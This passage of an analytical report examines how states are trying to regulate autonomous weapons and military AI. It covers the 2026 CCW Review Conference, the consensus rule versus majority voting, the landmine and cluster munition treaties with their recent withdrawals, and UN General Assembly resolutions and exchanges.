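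In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a CCW protocol, a separate treaty attached to the convention. An expert group would meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and wrote much of the most detailed reporting on the conference.

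Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, released a slower version on 23 October. He suggested 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). This gave hesitant governments an extra year but kept the words "negotiate" and "protocol", which mattered most to treaty supporters.

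### From "negotiate a protocol" to "elaborate an instrument"

The conference nearly failed before substantive talks began. Russia wanted to restrict when observers could speak, chiefly because of the EU's statements about Ukraine, and it could block the agenda because agendas, like treaties, require consensus. Two annual CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, had just ended without adopting an agenda, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Russia had used the same tactic two years earlier, when it forced the CCW's annual meeting to proceed informally, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

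On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The other states got around the objection by talking informally. Russia kept observers out of the talks, according to reporting by Politico and the US broadcaster NPR that Stanciuc summarises in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

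The US then proposed five more years of talks aimed at optional guidelines. A month earlier, the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's two-year plan, and about a dozen states supported the one-year timetable. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, then traces the changes to the draft described below.

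| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding "protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night into Saturday | A "protocol"; then a partly binding instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
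| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Each change removed a commitment. A CCW protocol binds the states that join it, but an instrument may not be binding. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" left open whether the instrument would limit any weapon. Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" removed the implication that governments were working towards a final deal and left them more room to keep discussing.

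Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" to the end. Its head of delegation said that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to agree to any negotiations, but other delegates suspected this was a tactic. A diplomat with no authority to compromise can be in a strong position, because the others must either give way or leave without an agreement.

Treaty supporters feared the second possibility. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said on Friday. According to another Brazilian comment, which Stanciuc takes from Politico, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because of the same fear. Buchanan and Tullock's argument that the most stubborn members do best under unanimity seems to describe that night fairly well, since Russia appeared ready to accept a failed conference and the treaty's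 supporters were not.

The hour-by-hour sequence rests on the account of Løvold, whose organisation has a strong view of the outcome. News agency reports broadly support it. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) says that by Friday evening Reuters had seen a draft that no longer committed states to binding rules, and had watched Russia raise repeated objections and minor amendments. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. A diplomat in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) blamed military powers for imposing many obstacles.

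Reuters reported that about 100 states supported binding rules. The campaigners' figure of 76 covers only states that had endorsed negotiations in the CCW on the basis of the September report, and a government can favour binding rules without endorsing those negotiations. By either count, supporters of a treaty far outnumbered the states that openly opposed one.

### Failure, or slow progress?

Under the final decision, a group of government experts will work on an instrument under international humanitarian law and report back in 2028. The decision does not call for the instrument to be legally binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the watered-down result to opposition from the US, Russia and Israel.

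Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted much more and hoped for a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states had merely put the problem off for two more years.

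Nakamitsu's view has some merit. The GGE's task was to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021 and to formulate "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and it is now to elaborate the instrument itself. Washington had asked for five years of work on optional guidelines but got two years of work on something that could still become binding. Russia had wanted a forum for discussions but accepted one that is supposed to produce a text.

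But the difference may be mostly a change in wording. "Elaborate, by consensus" is the same phrase that disappointed campaigners in 2021, and five years of work under successive mandates have not settled whether the result should be a treaty. Russia and the US can each block a binding text in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026. The deadline will put some pressure on them, but the GGE met its last deadline by removing many of the provisions that most states wanted.

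In November, Russia would tolerate work on an instrument as long as nobody called the work a negotiation. Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme predicts roughly this outcome.

### The case for consensus

Defenders of the CCW's consensus rule usually point first to the convention's membership. India told the preparatory committee that the convention was the right forum because it brought the major military powers together with a wider membership. South Korea made much the same point and warned that separate efforts could undermine one another. Even South Africa, which wanted negotiations to start, cautioned against moving them outside the convention.

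Singapore's delegate said that many governments consider a legally binding instrument the "gold standard", but that it could hardly count as effective if the states best able to build autonomous weapons did not join. On this view, treaty supporters gain little from winning a vote, and a weaker text that Russia, China and the US accept may do more good than a strong one they ignore.

A veto also protects interests that governments regard as vital. India told the committee that states "inhabit different security realities". A country that faces a larger or better-armed neighbour may see autonomous weapons as a way to defend itself, and would be wary of joining talks where other states could vote for a ban over its objections. It could refuse to join the resulting treaty, but might then face pressure to give up weapons that its neighbour was keeping.

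Finally, consensus produces texts that the powers have accepted, such as the 2019 principles and the September report. The US said that the CCW had "just shown that it can deliver", and In den Bosch argued that the report was evidence of the convention's value. If a government later fielded a weapon with no meaningful human supervision, others could point to words it had approved.

The value of having every military power in the talks depends on whether those powers behave differently as a result. If the Ukrainian investigators are right about the Zaporizhzhia drone, Russia was letting software choose targets in July 2026, while its diplomats were taking part in talks on human control. In September, Russia said that each state should decide how to exercise that control, a position that leaves it a great deal of freedom. Its presence in Geneva has let other governments hear its views and argue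 with them, but has not yet produced any visible restraint.

### The case against

Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has changed from "an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". Many multilateral forums try hard to reach consensus but vote if that fails. This gives states a reason to compromise, because a state that holds out may lose the vote. In the CCW, a state that holds out risks only the disapproval of the others.

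Issar also warns that such a system is "vulnerable to strategic exploitation". A state that can stop a meeting from starting can demand something unrelated in return for letting it go ahead. Russia's objection to the agenda, which had nothing to do with the merits of a treaty on autonomous weapons, is a good example. The same dispute had already disrupted two meetings about other weapons.

The objection also made the forum less open. Observers such as the Red Cross had contributed wording and legal advice throughout the GGE's work, and in den Bosch credited them with enriching it. To avoid the Russian veto, states moved into informal talks behind closed doors. The CCW still included every military power that week, but it lost much of the outside participation that its supporters also value.

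The most common complaint is about fairness. One government's refusal outweighed the support of at least 70 members, including many that might face these weapons without having any of their own. The Philippines told the preparatory committee that the subject should not be left mainly to the great military powers. Every member formally has the same veto, but a small country would find it much harder to hold up a conference for a week over a single word, because larger states have more ways to punish or isolate it.

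Consensus can also make a weak agreement look stronger than it is. Austria warned about a bad definition partly for this reason. Once 128 states have approved a narrow text, anyone who wants a broader one will have to justify reopening the matter, and the states that insisted on the narrow text can veto any change.

### Was it the membership or the voting rule?

The size of the forum seems to have had little to do with the result. Objections to a binding treaty came mainly from Russia and the US, though two EU diplomats told Politico that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted one. The wide membership probably made the talks more ambitious, because the pressure to negotiate came largely from states that are not major military powers.

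The large membership probably did hinder the talks, since 30 meeting days in three years is not much for 128 members. But the GGE finished its report on time. When the talks broke down in November, delegates had a short draft and knew exactly which words were in dispute.

A large forum can also hide how many opponents there are. As long as Russia was objecting, governments that shared its doubts had less need to speak up, and the US could criticise Russia's conduct over observers while benefiting from its refusal to negotiate. If Russia had given way, the US or another state might have objected instead, so Russia's agreement alone might not have been enough to produce a CCW treaty.

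The voting rule made a much clearer difference. The 70 members that favoured negotiations would have been enough for a simple majority of the 128 members, which is 65, but not for two-thirds, which is 86. The roughly 100 states that Reuters counted would have passed both thresholds, provided that nearly all of them were CCW members. Under either rule the conference could at least have voted on the two-year plan, whereas consensus required the plan's supporters to keep weakening it until Russia stopped objecting.

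The CCW has sometimes made law by consensus, however. Its members adopted a ban on blinding lasers in 1995 and a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. Norway cited the negotiating mandate for the 2003 protocol as a model for autonomous weapons. But no major power regarded blinding lasers as essential to its defence, and clearing unexploded shells does not require an army to give up a weapon it is counting on. The governments now investing in autonomous weapons do see them as important to their defence, which has given them a reason to use their veto against a treaty.

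A majority vote would have removed only the veto. Russia and the US could still have boycotted the negotiations or refused to join the protocol, leaving their armed forces as free as before. Supporters of a treaty would have had a stronger text with fewer of the relevant states behind it. Some of them have decided that this is better. Two days before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW, as governments had done for landmines and cluster munitions.

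## The landmine and cluster munition treaties: leaving the consensus forum

Governments have twice given up on negotiating in the CCW and written a weapons treaty elsewhere. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 prohibits weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area, where some lie unexploded until someone touches them. In each case, supporters agreed on a text within about 15 months of their first conference. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

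### How supporters organised the talks

In the mid-1990s, the Red Cross, several UN agencies and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of campaign groups, were calling for a total ban on antipersonnel mines. CCW members, who had to decide by consensus, agreed only to tighten the rules on using them. In October 1996, Canada held a conference in Ottawa for governments that wanted to go further. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a blog article, reports that 50 states and 24 observers attended. As the conference closed, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return within 14 months and sign a finished treaty.

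The talks on cluster munitions began in much the same way. In 2006, a few months after Israel used the weapons heavily in Lebanon, some CCW members proposed negotiating a protocol on them. Several others objected, which was enough to block the proposal. On the last day of the meeting, Norway announced that it would start its own talks.

The table compares the two processes. Its details come from Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which argues for also leaving the consensus forum to negotiate on autonomous weapons.

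| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Lead government | Canada | Norway |
| Main partners | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa, Switzerland | Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru |
| Condition for a full part in the final talks | Sign a declaration promising to negotiate a treaty by the end of 1997 | Endorse a declaration promising to negotiate a ban from an existing draft |
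| Votes needed on matters of substance | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| First conference | October 1996 | February 2007 |
| Agreed text | September 1997 | May 2008 |
| States in the final talks | 120 | 107 |
| Deadline for destroying stocks | 4 years | 8 years |
| Deadline for clearing land | 10 years | 10 years |

Any government that promised to work towards a ban could take part, and those that would not could still attend the final mine talks as observers. Delegates therefore did not have to spend years arguing about whether to have a treaty at all, as they have in the CCW.

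Some disagreements remained despite the promise. The United States joined the 1997 negotiations and asked for a geographic exception, changes to the definition of a mine and a right to make reservations. Campaigners successfully lobbied against all three. The United States could have blocked the treaty if the talks had required consensus, but under the two-thirds rule it could only refuse to sign.

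Neither set of talks needed a vote on substance. Human Rights Watch thinks the possibility of a vote was enough to make governments compromise. This is plausible, but participants had already promised to seek a ban as a condition of entry and might have agreed anyway. Both processes combined this condition with majority voting, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Norway and its partners, who organised the cluster munition talks, also wrote a single text, collected suggestions at each conference and revised it themselves. UN negotiators often put disputed wording in brackets instead and carry every option forward, including the weakest. Only 46 states endorsed the aim of a ban in Oslo in February 2007, but more than 100 attended the later conferences. Norway also sponsored delegates from poorer countries, with help from the UN Development Programme.

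Campaigners had more influence than they have in the CCW. The ICBL brought mine survivors and military veterans to the talks and persuaded governments to include help for victims in the treaty. One American negotiator reportedly called the result "a free for all". In the cluster munition talks, campaigners could speak throughout but could not formally propose wording. The Red Cross circulated legal analyses of the drafts and suggested amendments.

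Neither group of organisers was an alliance. Five of the eleven governments that led the mine talks belonged to NATO, and they went ahead without the United States, NATO's most powerful member. The other six included neutral European states as well as Mexico, the Philippines and South Africa, so the treaty would have been hard to dismiss as a Western project.

### What the treaties changed

The clearest effects are on the states that joined. The Mine Ban Treaty came into force in March 1999 and had 166 members by 2025, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), a summary of the ICBL's annual research. Global Rift, citing the 2026 edition, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines, and that 32 members have cleared every minefield they knew of. Without the treaty, some armies would still have scrapped old mines, but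 probably fewer of them and without a fixed deadline.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions is smaller, with 110 members in 2022. By then they had destroyed nearly 1.5 million weapons containing 178 million small bombs, or 99% of the stocks they had declared. Human Rights Watch knew of no report of any member using cluster munitions since the convention's adoption. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention.

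Casualty figures are harder to interpret. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, but have since risen again. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearing charity MAG, reports at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, or about 19 a day, up 10% from 2024. Of the victims, 84% were civilians.

Half of those casualties occurred in Myanmar and Syria, which are outside the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 in Myanmar, where both sides in a civil war lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria, where people are returning to contaminated land after the fall of the Assad government. The treaty probably saved lives where members cleared land and stopped laying mines. But casualty totals also depend on where wars are fought and on armed groups that make their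 own mines, so the totals alone are a poor measure of the treaty's effect.

The treaties' effect on the behaviour of states that refused to join is less certain. Global Rift says that even the major holdouts largely avoided using antipersonnel mines for years. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that many of the 47 non-members with cluster munitions were phasing them out. If stigma was the cause, the treaties influenced governments that never consented to them, which would weaken the claim that excluding opponents does little to change their behaviour. But armies may also have given up these weapons because they had bought better ones or had no war in which they wanted to use them.

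That restraint has not held up well in major wars. Russia has used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Myanmar, North Korea and Iran have also laid new ones, according to ABC News. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved sending antipersonnel mines in 2024. Stigma seems to restrain non-members much less when they or their partners are at war than when they have little need for a weapon.

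### Withdrawals since 2025

The treaty has also lost support among its own members. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving it. In a joint statement quoted in Semafor's *Poland and Baltic nations to quit landmine treaty over Russia threat* (2025), they said that their security situation "has fundamentally deteriorated" since they ratified the treaty, and cited growing military threats to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus. Finland also decided to leave.

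The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, according to Mines Action Canada (2025), and their withdrawals took effect six months later. Finland's took effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February, according to MAG. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls these five withdrawals the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Because Lebanon joined in the meantime, membership fell only from 166 to 162.

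Among the departing states, Finland finished destroying a million mines in 2015, and Poland more than a million in 2016. According to an analysis on ReliefWeb, a UN humanitarian information service, the five countries have held little public debate about where their armies might lay mines, and none about how to keep civilians away from them.

Tamar Gabelnick, the ICBL's director, said that abandoning limits on warfare just when a war might be coming showed "remarkably bad faith." Limits that governments keep only while they feel safe will not protect many people. The departing governments could reply that they accepted the ban when an invasion seemed far less likely, and that Russia, the country they fear, never accepted it. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in, so the border alone does not explain who left.

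Ukraine is in a more difficult legal position. The treaty allows a member to withdraw on six months' notice, but a member that is at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. In June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine would withdraw. In an address quoted by The Washington Times (2025), he said that Russia had never joined and used mines "with extreme cynicism". Ukraine then told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. Landmine Monitor calls the suspension unlawful, and Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts also reject it.

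Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". According to the ICBL's researchers, Ukraine has used mines too, even though mines and unexploded weapons may already contaminate almost a quarter of its territory.

The withdrawals suggest that a rule worth following even if rivals don't can later stop being worth it. After the Cold War, most European governments did not expect to fight a large land war and could give up mines whatever Russia did. By 2025, five of them had decided that they could no longer do this.

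### The case for doing it again

Human Rights Watch wants governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way. In its 2022 report, it proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control or that target people, and regulating all others. It recommends four features of the earlier talks: a shared purpose, majority voting, a firm deadline, and wide participation by governments, international organisations and campaigners. Governments could organise the new talks themselves or start them through the UN General Assembly.

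Some governments worry that leaving the CCW would look like bad faith after years of work there. Human Rights Watch replies in the report that a new process need not end the old one. It adds that the CCW's 2019 principles describe the convention as "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which leaves room for others.

The UN secretary-general is the official depositary of both earlier treaties and convenes their members' meetings, which counts against others' doubts that a treaty from outside the UN would be legitimate. In 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 members, compared with 126 for the CCW and between 96 and 119 for its individual protocols.

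The objection most relevant to the trade-off between inclusiveness and efficiency is that the leading military powers would stay away. Human Rights Watch points out that more than half of the countries with cluster munitions, and two-thirds of those that had made or used them, took part in the process that banned them. It also sees the absence of the strongest opponents as an advantage, because negotiators could concentrate on what the majority wanted. This is a somewhat unusual sense of "inclusive", since the talks would be open to more kinds of participants than the CCW is, but governments that opposed a treaty would have no say in its content.

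There may be enough support to begin talks outside the consensus forum. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count midway through the November 2026 Review Conference, which then failed to agree on treaty negotiations. Ninety-eight is about twice the 50 states that took part in Ottawa in 1996 or the 46 that endorsed a cluster munitions ban in Oslo in 2007.

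However, a government can support a treaty but be unwilling to leave the CCW, as South Africa is. The CCW's new mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. In November, Herlofson of the Norwegian Red Cross called for a parallel process. That would need a government to announce a deadline, gather partners and host the first conference before anyone knows how many states will come, as Canada and Norway did.

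### Why autonomous weapons may be different

Mines were a cheap, old technology, and by the 1990s many governments thought their armies could manage without them. The countries investing most in autonomous weapons expect large military benefits from them, so they have much more to lose from a ban than those governments did.

The withdrawals make this problem look worse. If Finland and Poland would not give up mines while Russia kept them, they will probably be even less willing to give up a weapon they think could decide a war. An autonomous weapons treaty might lack the support of Russia's neighbours from the start, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty had time to grow before most of them left.

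Inspectors can also count mines and watch them being destroyed. A drone's autonomy is harder to verify, because a software change may let a drone that waited for an operator's approval on one flight choose its own target on the next. Investigators can sometimes examine the wreckage after an attack, as Ukrainian investigators did in Zaporizhzhia, but they may not be able to tell whether a person approved the target.

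The difference is smaller than it appears, because a ban on using a weapon need not depend on prior inspections. Records of how an attack was authorised could help, but a government would have to keep them honestly and let others see them.

It may also be harder to say what a treaty on autonomous weapons prohibits. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids all antipersonnel mines, so anyone who finds a newly laid one knows that somebody has broken the norm. Under a two-tier treaty, whether a weapon was under "meaningful" control would often be a matter of judgment, and a government could deny wrongdoing even if everyone agreed on the facts.

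Finally, campaigners against mines could show what the weapons had already done. Survivors spoke at the conferences, and deminers described the land they were clearing. Autonomous weapons have fewer documented victims, partly because proving that no human chose the target is hard. Campaigners against them have to rely more on warnings about the future, although the ban on blinding lasers shows that governments will sometimes prohibit a weapon before it is in wide use.

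### Could stigma reach the holdouts?

Supporters reply that a treaty can influence states that never join it. Human Rights Watch (2022) told a CCW meeting that a treaty would help prevent arms races and the spread of these weapons "by stigmatizing the removal of human control". A general might hesitate to use a weapon that most of the world has outlawed. A company might prefer to sell a version that requires an operator's approval if many potential customers could not legally buy one without that requirement.

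Allies offer a more practical way to influence the United States. Both earlier treaties forbid members to help anyone else carry out a banned activity. If an autonomous weapons treaty did the same, a NATO country that joined might have to refuse to help American forces use a prohibited system in a joint operation. The United States would then have a reason to keep human operators in control when it fought alongside that country, but also a reason to press its allies not to join.

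This influence would be uneven. The United States needs allies and has a free press that can investigate its attacks, while Russia's government has less to fear from public criticism. Stigma could therefore restrain one side in a war more than the other, much as Ukraine complains the Mine Ban Treaty has done.

Even so, countries other than the leading powers could also build or import autonomous weapons. A treaty with a hundred members would not determine what Russia or the United States does, but it could keep these weapons out of many other armed forces, including those of some countries that neither power would think to invite to a small negotiation.

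## The UN General Assembly: all states, majority vote

Governments that are tired of vetoes in the CCW can also turn to the UN General Assembly. It has 193 members and decides by vote, so a military power can be outvoted. Russia lost votes on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, the last time alongside the United States. But so far the majority has mainly used its votes to encourage the CCW's work.

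### How the disarmament committee works

The Assembly handles disarmament in its First Committee, which meets every autumn and includes every UN member. Any state can submit a draft resolution, seek co-sponsors and ask for a vote. The committee can only recommend a text, so the full Assembly votes again, usually in December. The totals differ because some delegations miss one of the votes. In 2024, Botswana, Grenada and three other countries added their support in the second vote, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

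A simple majority is enough to adopt a text, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. A government that dislikes a draft can argue against it and request separate votes on individual passages, which takes time but cannot stop a text that most states want. United Nations records show that in 2023 the committee voted 11 times on parts of Austria's first draft before approving the whole.

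Because resolutions pass easily, the Assembly adopts many of them. In December 2024, it adopted 72 texts from the committee in two meetings, with nearly 200 recorded votes, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Reaching Critical Will calls the committee a "resolution-generating machine" that votes on repetitive texts year after year.

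Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can recommend what states should do about their weapons but cannot order them to do it. A government that votes for a resolution takes on no legal duty. The Assembly does control what the UN itself does, so it can request a report, convene a meeting, set up a working group or call a treaty conference. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons was negotiated at a conference the Assembly called, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

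### Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons

Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In the first, the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In the second, it set up the consultations held in New York in May 2025. In the third, it urged CCW members to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and encouraged further exchanges but did not schedule any.

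The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions. The 2023 committee figures come from the UN and the 2024 names from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). For 2025, the committee count comes from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and the Assembly vote from Bruun and colleagues.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | States voting against |
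|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour | In committee: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | In the Assembly: Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | In the Assembly: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Several governments changed their positions. The United States supported the 2024 resolution and opposed the next one, while Israel went from abstaining to voting no. Bruun and colleagues think the likely reasons include the new American administration, growing international tension and objections to the text. India moved in the other direction, opposing the first draft in committee, abstaining in the Assembly in 2024, and neither opposing nor abstaining in 2025. China abstained in all three years.

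The Assembly asked for less in 2025 than in 2024, when it had called a meeting, but it still lost the United States' vote. This reversal suggests that a modest text may not be enough to keep the great powers' support.

NATO members did not vote together either. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Türkiye all abstained in 2024. The first four moved to leave the Mine Ban Treaty a few months later, probably for similar reasons. By December 2025 only Poland and Türkiye were still abstaining. Belgium was the only NATO member that Stop Killer Robots listed as a co-sponsor of that year's draft.

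In October 2026, 163 states voted for Austria's latest resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than in the committee vote a year earlier. The result gave treaty supporters little leverage at the CCW's Review Conference the following month.

The majority had the votes to open treaty negotiations in New York, or at least to schedule more meetings there. Stop Killer Robots found it "extremely disappointing" that the 2025 text did neither, and described the text as a modest attempt to support the CCW's expert group without prejudging the result. At the New York consultations, most states still considered the CCW the best forum for the time being. They presumably wanted to keep the military powers involved, so they let the CCW's consensus rule limit what they did in the General Assembly, where that rule does not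 apply.

A vote for one of these resolutions is also a poor guide to what a government would do next. About 160 states have supported Austria's texts, but only about 100 support binding rules, and some of those 100 do not want to negotiate outside the CCW. If Austria proposed starting treaty talks in New York, the proposal would probably pass, but by a much smaller margin.

### The Dutch and South Korean resolutions on military AI

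The Netherlands and South Korea, which also started the REAIM summits, lead a separate series of resolutions on AI in the military domain. The Assembly had not considered this wider subject before 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Earlier discussions took place in smaller groups outside the UN.

The Assembly adopted the first of these resolutions, 79/239, on 24 December 2024. It affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, and asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect views on uses other than autonomous weapons, which kept the subject separate from Austria's. In his report the following June, Guterres recommended that states take steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process".

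The sponsors were more cautious. Their second resolution, 80/58, provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch representative told the committee that the sponsors did not "presume a fixed endpoint".

The committee approved this draft by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, on 6 November 2025. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions. There, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States had voted for the first resolution a year earlier. By 2025 it was arguing that countries would lose control over their own affairs if the UN decided how AI should develop.

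China voted in favour, although it abstained on autonomous weapons the same day. Poland, Türkiye, Ukraine, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained on Austria's text but co-sponsored the Dutch and South Korean one. These governments seem willing to discuss military AI in general but wary of talks that could end in limits on a particular weapon.

At least 29 of NATO's 32 members sponsored resolution 80/58, based on a count of the main sponsors that Bruun and colleagues list. The United States, the alliance's most powerful member, voted against it. The other allies were close to a common position on this subject, and American opposition did not stop them from taking it to the UN.

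### The June 2026 exchanges

The UN's disarmament office held the exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices. States from every region attended, along with researchers, companies and campaign groups such as Privacy International. Small Wars Journal (2026) noted beforehand that individual states or organisations had started the earlier discussions, whereas these had a mandate from an overwhelming majority of the Assembly.

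Experts described how armed forces already use AI, including the US military's Maven system. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgment. Participants considered responses including a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill, and exchanges of information. They did not agree on any of these, but largely agreed that they should meet again.

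The United States stayed away. It had also opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies in the UN Disarmament Commission, a body of all UN members that makes recommendations by consensus. As a result, the commission could meet only informally in 2026, to discuss its working methods.

Russia attended and submitted a paper. Its delegation firmly opposed binding measures but said it could accept a dialogue on military AI if it worked by consensus, included everyone and involved all the major powers. It called the REAIM summits "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions. It proposed holding the dialogue in the Disarmament Commission. Just Security remarks that this was perhaps mischievous, since the United States had just prevented that body from meeting formally.

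Taken literally, Russia's conditions would allow the United States to prevent any talks by not attending, and would give every participant a veto over the results. It is therefore hard to tell whether Russia wanted talks or wanted to avoid them without openly refusing.

China supported a new UN process and criticised the absent Americans for weak oversight of their AI companies. Just Security expects China to be careful about anything that would limit its own military advantages. China has had to give up little by supporting the process, since nobody has yet proposed a specific limit in this series of talks.

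Most states at the exchanges wanted a new process at the UN, and many favoured an open-ended working group. Any UN member may join such a group, which can meet over several years and report to the Assembly. Several governments said the group should focus on a few subjects, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to spend the following months considering what the Assembly might do in the autumn.

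### What the UN launched in October 2026

On 20 October 2026, the UN announced a new initiative on military AI, separate from the working group. It came from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research body that relies on voluntary funding. The institute had opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June and was now adding a forum for "actors from every relevant sector", according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The Associated Press article calls this the first international forum for the key players on the issue, although the REAIM summits began in 2023.

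UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do but clearer about a related project to write voluntary guidelines for companies. The reasoning for the guidelines, which Khotcholava (2026) gives in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, is that companies make many of the important design choices long before an army uses a system. A third project concerns the misuse of AI by armed groups.

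Research and informal meetings are not negotiations between governments, though they may help diplomats prepare for them. Geiss said that the centre had received money from all five major nuclear powers, so the United States was willing to fund work on military AI at a UN institute four months after refusing to attend the exchanges. Funding research commits it to much less than joining talks that could produce recommendations.

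The committee does not appear to have created a new process in 2026. Just Security described the difficulty in July. The committee meets in October, but the CCW was not due to decide the future of its expert group until November. States could start a working group without knowing whether it would duplicate the CCW's work, or wait and lose time.

The CCW talks will now continue until 2028. This makes it easier to design a working group on other military uses of AI, since autonomous weapons already have a forum. It may also give cautious governments another reason to wait. The committee's next regular session is in autumn 2027.

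### Is a forum universal if a great power stays away?

The American absence would weaken any claim that a new UN process was universal. Just Security argues, however, that universality depends on whether all states can take part, and that the United States could join later.

This is a reasonable standard for fairness. Russia could complain that the REAIM organisers had not invited it, but the United States cannot make that complaint about the June exchanges. Keeping talks open to all states also matters because governments change. The United States supported both of the Assembly's resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons in 2024 and opposed both in 2025, so a later administration might change position again.

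It is a less useful standard for judging what the talks can achieve. Participants in Geneva discussed Maven, but no official from the United States, which uses it, was there to explain how officers check the software's suggestions, to say which safeguards would be practical or to promise any. Recommendations from such talks might influence other armed forces, but they would have to reach the American military by some other route.

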